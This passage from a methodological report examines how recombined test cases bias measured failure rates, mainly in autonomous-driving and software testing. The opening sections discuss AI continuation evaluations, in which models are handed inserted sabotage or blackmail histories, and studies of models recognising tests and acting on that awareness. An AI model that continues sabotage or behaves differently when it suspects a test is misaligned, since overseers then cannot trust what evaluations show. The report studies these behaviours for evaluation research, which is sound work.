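| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. But the handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, so the model must often have returned to its original plan later. A tester who reads only the next few lines could miss this.

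Sentences from other runs of the same model matched its style but came from a different train of thought, and they influenced the outcome no more than foreign sentences did. In a recombined episode, imitating the model's style may therefore hide an insertion without giving it the same influence as text the model wrote at that point.

Another possible reason for the difference is that the sentences weren't equally forceful. Macar and colleagues matched them to the intended meaning with a numerical measure of similarity, which doesn't guarantee equal force. A resampled sentence may express an ethical concern and also suggest what to do instead, while a handwritten one expresses only the concern. To rule this out, a tester could insert the same resampled sentences at unsuitable points.

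If models respond to whole histories as they do to single sentences, UK AISI's rates of 3 to 7% underestimate how readily those models would continue sabotage they had begun themselves. But the hedge-fund experiment showed that inherited histories can strongly influence a model, perhaps because 30 steps in one direction are harder to ignore than one sentence.

In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, longer pieces of reasoning did affect the model's answers. The model first answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers selected reasoning that led to this answer without mentioning the hint, then gave increasingly long portions of it to the same model without the hint. The model chose the wrong answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Text copied from one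 episode can therefore bring a hidden influence into another, even if the text looks ordinary.

### Telling a test from real use

A model may also stop because it suspects a test, even if it does not know who wrote its history. Results from two AISI studies seem to conflict on how well models can tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models were close to chance. In the later UK AISI study, all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked.

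The two results concern different tasks. Souly and colleagues recorded AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a language model summarise each task, then reran the tasks with simulated users and tools. The tested models saw a real and a simulated transcript and had to pick out the simulated one. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a preliminary version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage, the same models could already tell it from real use.

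In the earlier study, the simulated tools and users were convincing, but the subject of the task revealed that it was a test. The models often pointed out that the sabotage scenarios were more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary coding work. The later result therefore doesn't mean that models have learned to see through a simulation that used to fool them. Souly and colleagues argue that the models' suspicion does no harm if real tasks of the same kind would also arouse it. Testers will find that hard to check for continuation evaluations, because they have few real histories of sabotage for comparison.

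Even the 62% may partly reflect which model wrote the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, but each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself. The preliminary Opus 4.5 could have done slightly better than chance by detecting which of the two resembled its own writing.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but more recent evidence suggests that some do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's own documentation of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. This doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. After their work on Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's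 reasoning refers to a simulation.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate values, recognition and habit, a tester needs harmless actions that are as unusual for the model as the harmful ones. In the chatbot example, the harmful action is deleting the 40 questions. A harmless counterpart might be numbering all the result files in Roman numerals. The model should choose both about equally rarely when left to itself, and the tester should present each in the model's own style and in another model's. The three explanations then predict different results:

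| Past action | Good values | Recognition | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, own style | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Harmful, another model's style | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Harmless but unusual, own style | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Harmless but unusual, another model's style | Continues | Stops | Stops |

An ordinary continuation evaluation covers only the second row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The preference questions resemble the last two rows, and Opus 4.5's behaviour on them was closest to what habit predicts. The moral questions add harm but include no equally unusual harmless answer for comparison. Real models will probably stop in some cases and continue in others, so the tester would compare how often they continue in each row.

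Harmful actions in a model's own style are the hardest to obtain. Resampling produces genuine examples, but if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, collecting 100 examples takes about a million runs. Mythos 5 would need far fewer, since it misbehaved so often in AISI's original tests. For better-behaved models, a tester could show the model examples of its genuine work and ask it to write the harmful steps. This makes it less obvious that the steps were inserted, but the model might not have chosen them on its own.

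A simpler experiment leaves the history unchanged and varies who the model believes wrote it. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its earlier text might be foreign. Its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the type of insertion. However, the warning also told the model not to let foreign text steer it, so part of the increase may come from the model following that instruction. A plain note that another agent had done the earlier work would avoid this problem, and a real handover between agents could well include one.

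## How do invalid test cases bias a measured failure rate?

A car that takes over too late to brake fails a test that no car could pass. A model that disowns an inserted history may pass a test that it would have failed on a history of its own. If a test set mixes invalid cases like these with valid ones, the measured failure rate is

m = (1 − s)·v + s·u

where s is the share of invalid cases, v is the failure rate on the valid cases and u is the failure rate on the invalid ones. The bias is the difference between m and v:

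m − v = s·(u − v)

Invalid cases therefore raise the rate if they fail more often than valid ones, and lower it if they fail less often.

Suppose an automated driver crashes in 2% of valid motorway approaches. If 4% of the test cases are invalid because the join between fragments leaves so little room that any car would crash, the measured rate is 5.9%, almost three times the correct rate. The bias is 0.04 × (100 − 2), or 3.9 percentage points.

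Suppose a model would continue sabotage in 10% of cases where it had begun the sabotage itself. It recognises 30% of the inserted histories as foreign and continues the sabotage in only 1% of those, but treats the rest as its own. The measured rate is 7.3%, 2.7 points too low.

When failures are rare, invalid cases can cause much larger overestimates than underestimates. If 5% of the cases are invalid and never fail, the measured rate is 95% of the rate among valid cases. But if those invalid cases fail 60% of the time and valid cases fail once in 10,000, the measured rate is about 3%, or 300 times too high. A large underestimate requires most of the cases to be invalid, which is possible in a continuation evaluation because every history comes from outside the tested model.

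### Searching for failures

Invalid cases make up a much larger share of the failures than of the test set. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate tests, of which 5% are invalid and fail 60% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. On average, the result is:

| | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 50 | 30 |
| Valid | 950 | 9.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39.5 |

The measured rate is 3.95% instead of 1%, and about 76% of the failures are invalid.

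An evolutionary search makes this worse because it builds each generation from the most dangerous cases of the last. If it keeps only the failures, 76% of the parents are invalid. If the offspring of invalid parents are also invalid, and valid and invalid cases fail at the same rates as before, 46% of the second generation fails, and 99.5% of those failures are invalid. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid cases by u/v, which is 60 in this example.

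Real searches are usually less extreme, since they also find harder valid cases, which raises v. But a score that counts only collisions or near misses does not favor a realistic approach over an impossible one, and an unavoidable crash gets the best possible score. This may be one reason most or all of the crashes AV-Fuzzer found were not the tested car's fault.

According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), a driver in a real crash forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk and makes an emergency response before the collision, but simulated crashes often leave out that response. A search for collisions will tend to favour this omission, because another driver who brakes or swerves in time prevents the crash.

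A tester who knows only that 5% of the cases are invalid can't correct the measured rate, because 3.95% is compatible with any failure rate on valid cases from 0 to 4.2%. Reviewing the failures helps more, and there are only about 40. But a tester who removes the 30 invalid failures must also remove the invalid cases that passed. Otherwise the corrected rate is 0.95% instead of 1%. The error is small here, but it would halve the rate if half the cases were invalid.

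### Realistic values in unrealistic combinations

Recombination can produce strange cases even when every individual value comes from a recording. Suppose half of the recorded drivers travel at 10 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres, and the other half at 30 metres per second with a gap of 45. All of them are 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. A tester then draws speeds and gaps independently:

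| Speed | Gap | Time gap | Share in recordings | Share after recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.5 s | 50% | 25% |
| 10 m/s | 45 m | 4.5 s | 0% | 25% |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 0.5 s | 0% | 25% |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 1.5 s | 50% | 25% |

If the vehicle in front brakes hard and the tested car brakes equally hard 0.6 seconds later, the tested car needs a gap of 6 metres at the lower speed and 18 metres at the higher one to avoid a crash. It would crash in none of the recorded combinations but in a quarter of the recombined ones.

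The speeds and the gaps each still have the same distribution as in the recordings, so a test that checks each distribution separately against the recordings would find nothing wrong. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to earlier work and proposes a measure that compares whole scenarios instead.

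Their measure uses the *Wasserstein distance* D. If each set of scenarios is a pile of earth, D is the smallest average distance anyone would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. They split the recordings into a training set, from which they generate new scenarios, and a test set that they hold back. The score is

D(generated, test) + 0.25 × [D(generated, test) − D(generated, training)]

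and lower is better. The second term penalises generated scenarios that resemble the training recordings more closely than the held-back ones. Without it, a generator could score well by copying its training data.

The data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 people, mostly on motorways, and contained 1,150 episodes in which the vehicle in front slowed down. de Gelder and colleagues described each episode with 53 numbers, compressed these to four and generated 10,000 new scenarios from their estimated joint distribution. The new scenarios scored 0.84, compared with 0.97 for copies of the training recordings. When they treated the four numbers as independent, the score rose to 0.99.

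Assuming independence did not always worsen the score. For 289 episodes in which another vehicle cut in, it improved the score slightly, from 1.30 to 1.28, perhaps because there was too little data to estimate the dependence well. For the braking episodes with four hand-picked parameters, it improved the score under one method of estimating the distribution and made it much worse under another. Testers should therefore check the assumption on their own data.

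A good score doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate, because the score is an average over all generated scenarios. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 is impossible and lies 10 units from anything in the recordings, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single parameter such as initial speed. These scenarios raise the score by only about 0.01. But if they always end in a crash and the correct failure rate is one in 100,000, the measured rate is about 100 times too high.

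### Missing from the recordings

A gap of half a second at 108 km/h is dangerous, but some drivers do follow that closely. Its absence from the recordings might only mean that the recordings are short. A type of event that makes up 1% of all cut-ins has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 289, so its absence can't show that it is rarer than one in 100. de Gelder and colleagues warn that their generator is unlikely to produce emergency braking or reckless cut-ins if the data contains none.

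Filtering out everything unusual can therefore bias the rate downwards. Suppose 1% of the valid cases are rare hazards, and the tested car fails in 40% of these and 0.1% of the others. The correct rate is 0.5%. If a strict filter removes the hazards along with the invalid cases, the measured rate drops to 0.1%. Filtering leaves the rate unbiased only if the car fails as often in the valid cases that are removed as in those that are kept, which is unlikely when most failures occur in unusual situations.

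Even a filter meant to remove only unavoidable crashes can remove avoidable ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes "infeasible" cases from a test of basic driving skills. For cut-ins, the second part of the study sets the limit of feasibility at the hardest braking recorded from human drivers. But drivers rarely brake as hard as their cars allow, so an automated car might avoid some of the excluded crashes.

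Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that a driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, such as traffic violations. Anything beyond that lies outside its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which it was designed. They know of no method for defining this domain completely, so its boundary is vague. Two testers could agree on what happened in every crash and still report different failure rates, because one counts a collision with a driver who ran a red light and the other excludes it.

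Unusual combinations are often worth keeping when the goal is to find faults. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) argue that realistic scenarios alone may not cover all the conditions that a safety standard requires. They tested an adaptive cruise control by dividing each continuous parameter, such as speed, into three ranges and covering every pair of ranges and other settings at least once. Within each range, they drew values at random, regardless of how often those values occur in traffic. These sets of 80 scenarios detected more of the 50 deliberately faulty versions of the cruise control than sets with fixed values chosen by experts. This is good evidence that the method helps find faults, but not that it can estimate failure rates.

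### Weighting each case by its probability

A tester can include many dangerous cases and still estimate the real failure rate by giving each case an *importance weight*:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and fᵢ is 1 if case xᵢ fails and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the case occurs in real use, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the tester generates it.

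Suppose the vehicle in front brakes hard in one of every 1,000 real approaches. A tester makes it brake hard in 500 of 1,000 tests, and the tested car crashes in 50 of those 500 and in none of the others. The raw crash rate is 5%. Each hard-braking test has a weight equal to the real frequency of hard braking divided by its frequency in the tests, or 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The weighted crash rate is therefore 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

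The result depends directly on P. If hard braking really occurs once in 500 approaches, the correct estimate is twice as high. A case that can't occur drops out only if the tester estimates its P as zero. A tester who estimated P by assuming that speed and gap are independent would give considerable weight to half-second gaps that might never occur.

The generator must also cover every kind of case that could lead to a real failure, so Q must be above zero wherever P is. If the tester never generates cut-ins, no weighting can account for the crashes they cause. Generating a kind of case very rarely is allowed in theory but makes the estimate unstable. In the example, an ordinary approach has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. A single crash in an ordinary approach would raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to 21 in 10,000.

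### Crash rates from hostile traffic

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this method to simulated motorway driving. They first used recordings made in Michigan to simulate natural traffic. Once a second, each simulated vehicle takes one of 33 actions (31 accelerations or a lane change to either side), with the probabilities observed in similar recorded situations.

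They then made the traffic more hostile, but only at critical moments and for one vehicle at a time. For each action u of that vehicle in state s, they multiplied its natural probability P(u | s) by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. After scaling these products to add up to 1, they mixed them with the natural probabilities:

Q(u | s) = ε·P(u | s) + (1 − ε)·C(u | s)

where C is the scaled product. As long as ε is above zero, every natural action remains possible, so the coverage condition holds. It also limits the weights. With ε = 0.1, no single action can have a weight above 10, although the weights of several altered actions multiply. Feng and colleagues altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of the actions of nearby vehicles.

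One of the two simulated cars crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre runs, or about once every five miles. After weighting, the estimate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, compared with one per 479,000 miles for human drivers on US highways. The raw rate made a car safer than human drivers look unfit for the road. The weighted test needed about 23,000 runs to reach the chosen precision, against 141 million in natural traffic.

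Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to decide how strongly to favour hostile actions, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. A simulated car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in this traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic. The weighted rate agreed with the natural one within the precision of the test. However, the 234 million natural runs would have included only about 37 crashes at that rate, so the comparison could easily have missed a 25% difference.

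In one variant of the training, the network learned from the hostile traffic it was currently producing. Crashes became much more common as training progressed, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, probably because the network concentrated on a few kinds of crash and rarely produced the others. A test that finds more failures therefore does not necessarily measure their frequency better.

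These estimates can only be as realistic as the natural traffic they are based on. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The rates agree partly because the researchers had adjusted the probabilities of simulated drivers' errors, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, until the frequencies of different crash types matched real statistics.

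In this traffic, the open-source driving system Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate comes from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site. Autoware received the true positions of all other vehicles, so the rate leaves out crashes it would cause by failing to detect something. A moderate error in the traffic model wouldn't account for a thousandfold difference, but if a system drives about as safely as a person, such an error could change which of the two appears safer.

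### Weights for language models and for joins

The probabilities are available for text that a language model writes itself. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's parameters so that it produces a chosen rare event more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

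The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events that rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the correct value. Yang and colleagues also warn that an altered model may produce one form of an event often and almost never produce another. The estimate can then fall sharply even though the event has become more frequent.

The method also holds the prompt fixed, so it measures how often the model fails in a given situation but not how often users create that situation. For recombined episodes, testers usually don't know the second frequency. To weight the refund example, a tester would need to know how often a customer whose parcel has shipped goes on to ask for a cancellation, and neither transcript contains that information. The proximity weights in pseudo-simulation reflect distance rather than these frequencies, so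 they don't turn its scores into real failure rates.

Feng and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2021 study because their simulator generated every action from known probabilities. A tester who joins recorded fragments has to estimate how often the combination occurs, using a larger collection of recordings or a model of behaviour. Without that estimate, the tester can report how often the agent fails in the recombined situation, but not how often that failure would occur in use.

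### When the fragments suit one competitor

It may seem that invalid cases do no harm when the aim is only to rank two agents on the same test. But the difference between their measured rates is

m_A − m_B = (v_A − v_B) + (b_A − b_B)

where b_A and b_B are the biases for agents A and B. The biases cancel only if they are equal, and they often won't be, because the same history can be reachable for one agent and foreign to the other.

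Suppose a continuation evaluation uses transcripts from an older model by the company that developed model A. Model A takes them for its own, while model B, from another company, recognises 40% of them as foreign:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on histories it takes for its own | 4% | 5% |
| Histories it recognises as foreign | 0% | 40% |
| Failure rate on those | – | 1% |
| Measured failure rate | 4% | 3.4% |

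Model B appears safer, even though it fails more often than model A when it treats the history as its own. Model A is at a disadvantage here because it resembles the source of the transcripts.

In driving, a system is more likely to benefit from resembling the recorded driver. If the recordings come from a car that drives like car A, log replay causes few rear-end crashes for car A but more for car B, which brakes earlier. Suppose car B would crash in 1% of real approaches and car A in 2%. If the replay causes an additional crash in 5% of car B's runs and in none of car A's, car B gets a worse score even though it is safer.

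In OpenAI's comparison, using old conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A bias of that size may be acceptable for a rough forecast, but a much smaller one could reverse the order of two models whose rates differ by 20%.

Selecting cases by their results also biases a measured failure rate, even if every case is valid. Suppose two agents each fail at random in 10% of runs, and a tester keeps the cases in which agent A failed. Agent A's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%, while agent B's is about 10%. Rerunning agent A removes this effect, because it would again fail about 10% of the time. But if a search has found situations in which agent A is consistently weak, rerunning it doesn't remove the bias, because nobody has searched as hard for agent B's weaknesses.

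Importance weights can correct for such a search when the probabilities are known. Feng and colleagues (2021) estimated the danger of each action with a stand-in for the tested car, since a tester usually doesn't know how that car makes decisions. A poor stand-in makes the test slower but doesn't bias the weighted rate. Similarity to the stand-in didn't guarantee a faster test, since the car built from the same driver models as the stand-in needed almost four times as many runs as the other car.

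When the probabilities are unknown, a tester can build one set of cases from agent A's recordings and another from agent B's, and run both agents on both sets. If one agent has the lower failure rate on one set and the other agent has it on the other, the tester can't conclude which agent is safer.

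## Which checks separate valid recombinations from invalid ones?

Testers have to find invalid cases before they can remove them or correct a failure rate for them. No single check covers all five requirements. A program can compare speeds or order numbers in milliseconds, but determining whether a situation is likely or solvable requires real data, further simulation or human judgement. Checks can also accept invalid cases or reject real hazards.

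### Physical limits and maps

The checks that need the least computation compare each case with fixed limits. A program calculates every vehicle's acceleration from one frame to the next and its sideways acceleration in bends, and looks for vehicles that overlap or leave the road. This catches a vehicle that loses half its speed in a tenth of a second, but not a road that turns from dry to wet during a stop, because no vehicle exceeds a limit.

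*Bug2Scenario* (2026) also checks whether a case still serves its purpose. The tool starts from a known failure of a driving system and has a language model write variations of it. Before each run, it checks the file format, the placement of the vehicles and whether the tested car can complete its route. The route must still pass through the place that mattered in the original failure, so a variation of a red-light failure has to include a traffic light. After the run, the tool can classify a case as invalid instead of passed or failed, for example because the simulation was unreliable, which keeps broken runs out of the failure rate.

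Checks on stored frames miss what happens between frames. DeepScenario, a public collection of 33,530 simulated driving scenarios, stores each vehicle's position every half second. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, reconstructed 1,050 of its collisions. In 122 of them, the vehicles didn't overlap in any frame because the crash happened between two frames or after the last one. Two cars approaching head-on at 20 metres per second each get 20 metres closer in half a second, so they could pass through each other without overlapping in a stored frame.

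Strict limits can also reject real drives. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded another vehicle with the sensors of an automated prototype. The prototype estimated the vehicle's speed mostly from changes in its position, so the speed estimates lagged and contradicted the recorded positions. A program that required speeds and positions to agree exactly would reject this drive. A tester can measure such false alarms by first running every check on unaltered recordings.

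### Facts that must agree at the join

For software agents, lists of facts take the place of physical limits. Each fragment has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *postconditions*, which are true when it ends. The refund conversation requires a pending order and ends with a cancelled one. The parcel conversation ends with a shipped order, so a program only has to compare the lists to reject a test case in which the refund conversation follows it. The lists should contain only facts from the database, since a customer may be wrong about the order.

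In their 2019 paper *CodeAlchemist*, Han, Oh and Cha tested JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run the programs on web pages. They cut 63,692 example programs into fragments and kept 49,800 of the fragments. For each one, their tool recorded which variables it needed, which it defined, and whether each variable was a number, a function or something else. The tool could then place a fragment that calls a function only after a fragment that defines one.

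Of 100,000 programs built this way, 60.7% ran their first statement without an error and 30.0% ran the first three. For jsfunfuzz, an established tool that generates programs from a grammar instead of joining fragments, the figures were 24.7% and 1.8%. The better comparison is CodeAlchemist with its preconditions switched off, which produced 5.7 times fewer valid programs on average.

Even with preconditions, 70% of the programs failed by the third statement. One reason is that the tool inferred the preconditions from runs of the example programs. If a variable was a number in one run and a list in another, the tool allowed both, although only one might work in the new program. The refund example has a similar weakness. If the recorded agent checked the order's status before the cut, the fragment after the cut might contain no sign that the status mattered.

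A high share of valid tests is a poor goal in itself. Han and colleagues point out that a generator that only wrote "a = 1" would score 100% on validity. Their own tool had a setting for how often it built new loops and similar structures. Lower values produced more valid programs, but the tool found the fewest distinct crashes when the setting was zero. Similarly, a tester of customer-service agents could get near-perfect validity by joining conversations only at points where the customer says thank you.

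Forcing an invalid test case to run can hide the fault it was meant to find. Programs generated by jsfunfuzz contain instructions that suppress errors so that the rest of the program can continue. Han and colleagues describe a known security fault that appears only without these instructions, because the instructions prevent the JavaScript engine from optimising the code. A tool simulator that returns "success" for every impossible request could also hide an agent's mistakes.

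In a related method, web testers record the requests that one visitor sends to a site, called a *user session*, and replay them as a test. These recordings are easy to collect, and they still work after programmers replace the software behind the site. To create a new test, a tester can follow one visitor's session up to a page that another visitor also opened, then continue with the other visitor's requests. The mixed session may try to pay for an empty basket if the first visitor never added anything to it.

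That request can still occur, because a real visitor could open the payment page from a bookmark. A browser must also handle any program a web page contains, including faulty ones. Invalid tests in these fields mostly waste time. But the refund example includes a tool result that the shop could never return, and a failure on it would mislead the tester.

### Running the case from the beginning

The strongest check that a case is reachable is to replay all its actions from a permitted starting point. In the refund example, the tool rejects the request to cancel the shipped order, which shows exactly where the case becomes impossible.

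If a run in the rebuilt environment reaches the situation where the fragments join, that situation is reachable for whoever chose the actions. This proves that the agent under test can reach it only if that agent chose the actions itself. A run that fails to reach the situation is much weaker evidence that it is unreachable, because the route may be rare or the rebuilt environment may be stricter than the real one.

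### Distance from recorded data

A program can estimate how plausible a case is by measuring how far it is from anything in the recordings. Images are a good way to test this because people can easily see whether one makes sense. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) used five generators to produce images of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects that a neural network misclassified. They counted an image as valid if a person could tell what it showed, which is a weaker condition than plausibility.

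Two automatic checkers tested the images, each using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so the checkers rejected images with large reconstruction errors. In addition, 220 people judged the images, with two people judging each one.

The checkers accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But the people also accepted most of the images, so a checker that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. On the handwritten digits, both checkers accepted all 19 images that people had found invalid and rejected only images that people could read.

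The checkers often rejected readable digits on grey backgrounds because ordinary images in the digit collection have black ones. The collection of everyday objects is so varied that the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct almost any edge or texture, so they accepted meaningless patchworks of familiar details. Both kinds of error could occur with traffic. A checker trained only on dry drives could reject a valid scene on a wet road, and it could accept a senseless situation made up entirely of ordinary movements. The agreement figures leave out images on which the two people disagreed, including about a quarter of the house numbers, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

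A valid image can still be a bad test if its expected answer is wrong. One generator turned pictures of the digit 5 into other convincing house numbers, but the expected answer remained 5. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, though only 9% of those still showed a 5. For most of the rest, the answer counted as the network's mistake may have been correct. A tester makes the same error by changing an order from pending to shipped but leaving "issues a refund" as the expected result.

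### Synthetic collisions and real ones

Song and colleagues compared DeepScenario's collisions with those that companies testing automated cars had reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports, they kept the 282 that were readable and in which no human was driving. The 1,049 synthetic collisions they kept came from runs of Apollo, the driving system that scenoRITA also tests, on simulated San Francisco streets.

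| | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The proportions are very different, mainly because DeepScenario used rain and darkness in about half of its tests. But when Song and colleagues ignored how often each combination occurred, the two collections looked similar. DeepScenario contained 24 distinct combinations of weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type, and 17 of them matched a California report exactly. The average distance from a synthetic combination to its nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 between real ones.

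This second comparison favours the synthetic collisions. Song and colleagues had removed duplicates, so a real combination could never be at distance zero from its nearest real neighbour, while a synthetic one could match a real one exactly. Splitting the California reports into two halves and measuring the distance between them would give a fairer standard. The 24 combinations are also all the possible ones for two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six kinds of collision. The result therefore shows that DeepScenario's settings resemble real conditions, but provides little information about its traffic.

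The five attributes don't include speeds or distances, so they can't be used to tell whether a rear-end collision on a clear day was a serious fault in the tested car or a replayed vehicle running into it from behind. The California figures are also an imperfect reference for representativeness. It rained on 18.6% of days in San Francisco in 2023, so the companies may have done little testing in the rain. The excluded reports may also include collisions in which the human took over just before the impact.

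### People and language models as judges

Many researchers check the cases by looking at them. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 studies, found that visual inspection was common and that generated scenarios still had problems with realism and consistency. People notice oddities that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a car that stops for no reason, but they can judge only a small number of cases.

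*Text2Scenario* (2025), a system that turns written descriptions into driving tests, had people rate 23 of its 368 scenarios. The average score for sensible driving was 0.95, and the raters were fairly consistent (0.76 on a standard measure of agreement). The sample is so small that even if all 23 had been perfect, more than a tenth of the 368 could still have been faulty. Raters who agree may also share a mistake, and they can't tell from looking at a scenario how often that scenario occurs.

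Human assessors can also check a test's outcome. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reconstructed crash reports in a simulator. In most cases, a program found as many traffic violations as human assessors had expected. Equal counts don't prove that the program found the same violations the assessors expected. The comparison also tests the scoring more than the plausibility of the traffic.

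Language models could judge far more cases than people can. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) made 512 variations of 64 DeepScenario scenarios, each by changing one value of the other vehicle by 1%. Three models judged each scenario ten times from a text description of positions, directions and speeds. GPT-3.5 classified the scenarios as realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

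The researchers treated every scenario as realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100%. The experiment measures how often a judge wrongly rejects a good case, but not how often it accepts a bad one. The judge of simulated tools in OpenAI's coding experiments at least had to choose between a real and a simulated version.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The size of a 1% change in a coordinate depends on the distance from the map's origin, and in the paper's example it would move the other vehicle by 2.7 metres, most of a lane's width. Wu and colleagues replayed all 512 variations and found them still realistic, but the judge had only the numbers and a short description of the road, which weren't enough to show that. DeepScenario's first author also told Song and colleagues that the simulator could throw a car into the air after a collision.

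In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (2025), Wu, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-5 accepted 61% of the scenarios, Mistral Small 3.2 74% and Llama 4 Maverick 80%. GPT-5 might have been too strict, or it might have noticed real faults that the other models missed. The test included no unrealistic scenarios, so its results can't show which explanation is correct.

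A stricter judge can be the better filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are invalid. If a judge accepts 80% of the valid cases and 40% of the invalid ones, 2.6% of the cases it accepts are invalid. If it accepts 61% and 5% instead, that share falls to 0.4%, but it discards more than a third of the valid cases. To measure both acceptance rates, a tester can break some valid cases on purpose, such as by changing a single order status, and mix them in. This test covers only the kinds of fault the tester thought of.

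Wu and colleagues suggest that a generator could search for scenarios with a high *robustness score*, which reflects how consistently a judge accepts a scenario and its variations. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes this score as a measure of realism. But a judge can consistently accept an unrealistic scenario, and a search for high scores will favour such cases. If a generator optimises for one check, the tester needs a different check to judge the results.

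### Could anyone have passed?

*Reachable-set analysis* checks whether a crash was avoidable. A program calculates every position the tested car could reach at each moment after the handover, given the limits on its braking, acceleration and steering. It then removes the positions that other vehicles occupy and the paths that lead through them. If no position is left at some moment, every possible path has ended in a crash, so the case is unfair.

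In the motorway example, braking alone couldn't prevent the crash when the handover came with a gap of 40 metres, but the car can also steer. At a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it moves two metres to the side in one second, enough to clear a vehicle two metres wide. Including the half-second response time, this takes 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle in front is still almost 18 metres away at that point.

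The crash is avoidable if the next lane is free, as it was in the original recording, but may be unavoidable if the tester has filled that lane with traffic from another drive. A rule that considers only braking would produce the same result in both cases.

The calculation usually simplifies the car's movements. If it allows slightly more than a real car can do, an empty set still proves that the crash was unavoidable, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that a real car could have escaped. The result also depends on what the other vehicles are allowed to do in the calculation. If they can do anything, almost no traffic will count as safe.

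A *reference driver*, human or automated, can instead show that a crash was avoidable by avoiding it from the same starting point. Wu and colleagues mention a variant in which the tester looks for other settings of the driving system that avoid the crash. For software agents, the reference is usually a worked solution or another agent that completes the task.

A case may be fair even if the reference agent fails it. If the agent solves a difficult but fair case in 20% of its attempts, there is an 11% chance that it will fail ten times in a row, and the tester would then wrongly discard the case. A weak reference agent therefore leads testers to discard the hardest fair cases first, and those are often the ones that distinguish between good agents.

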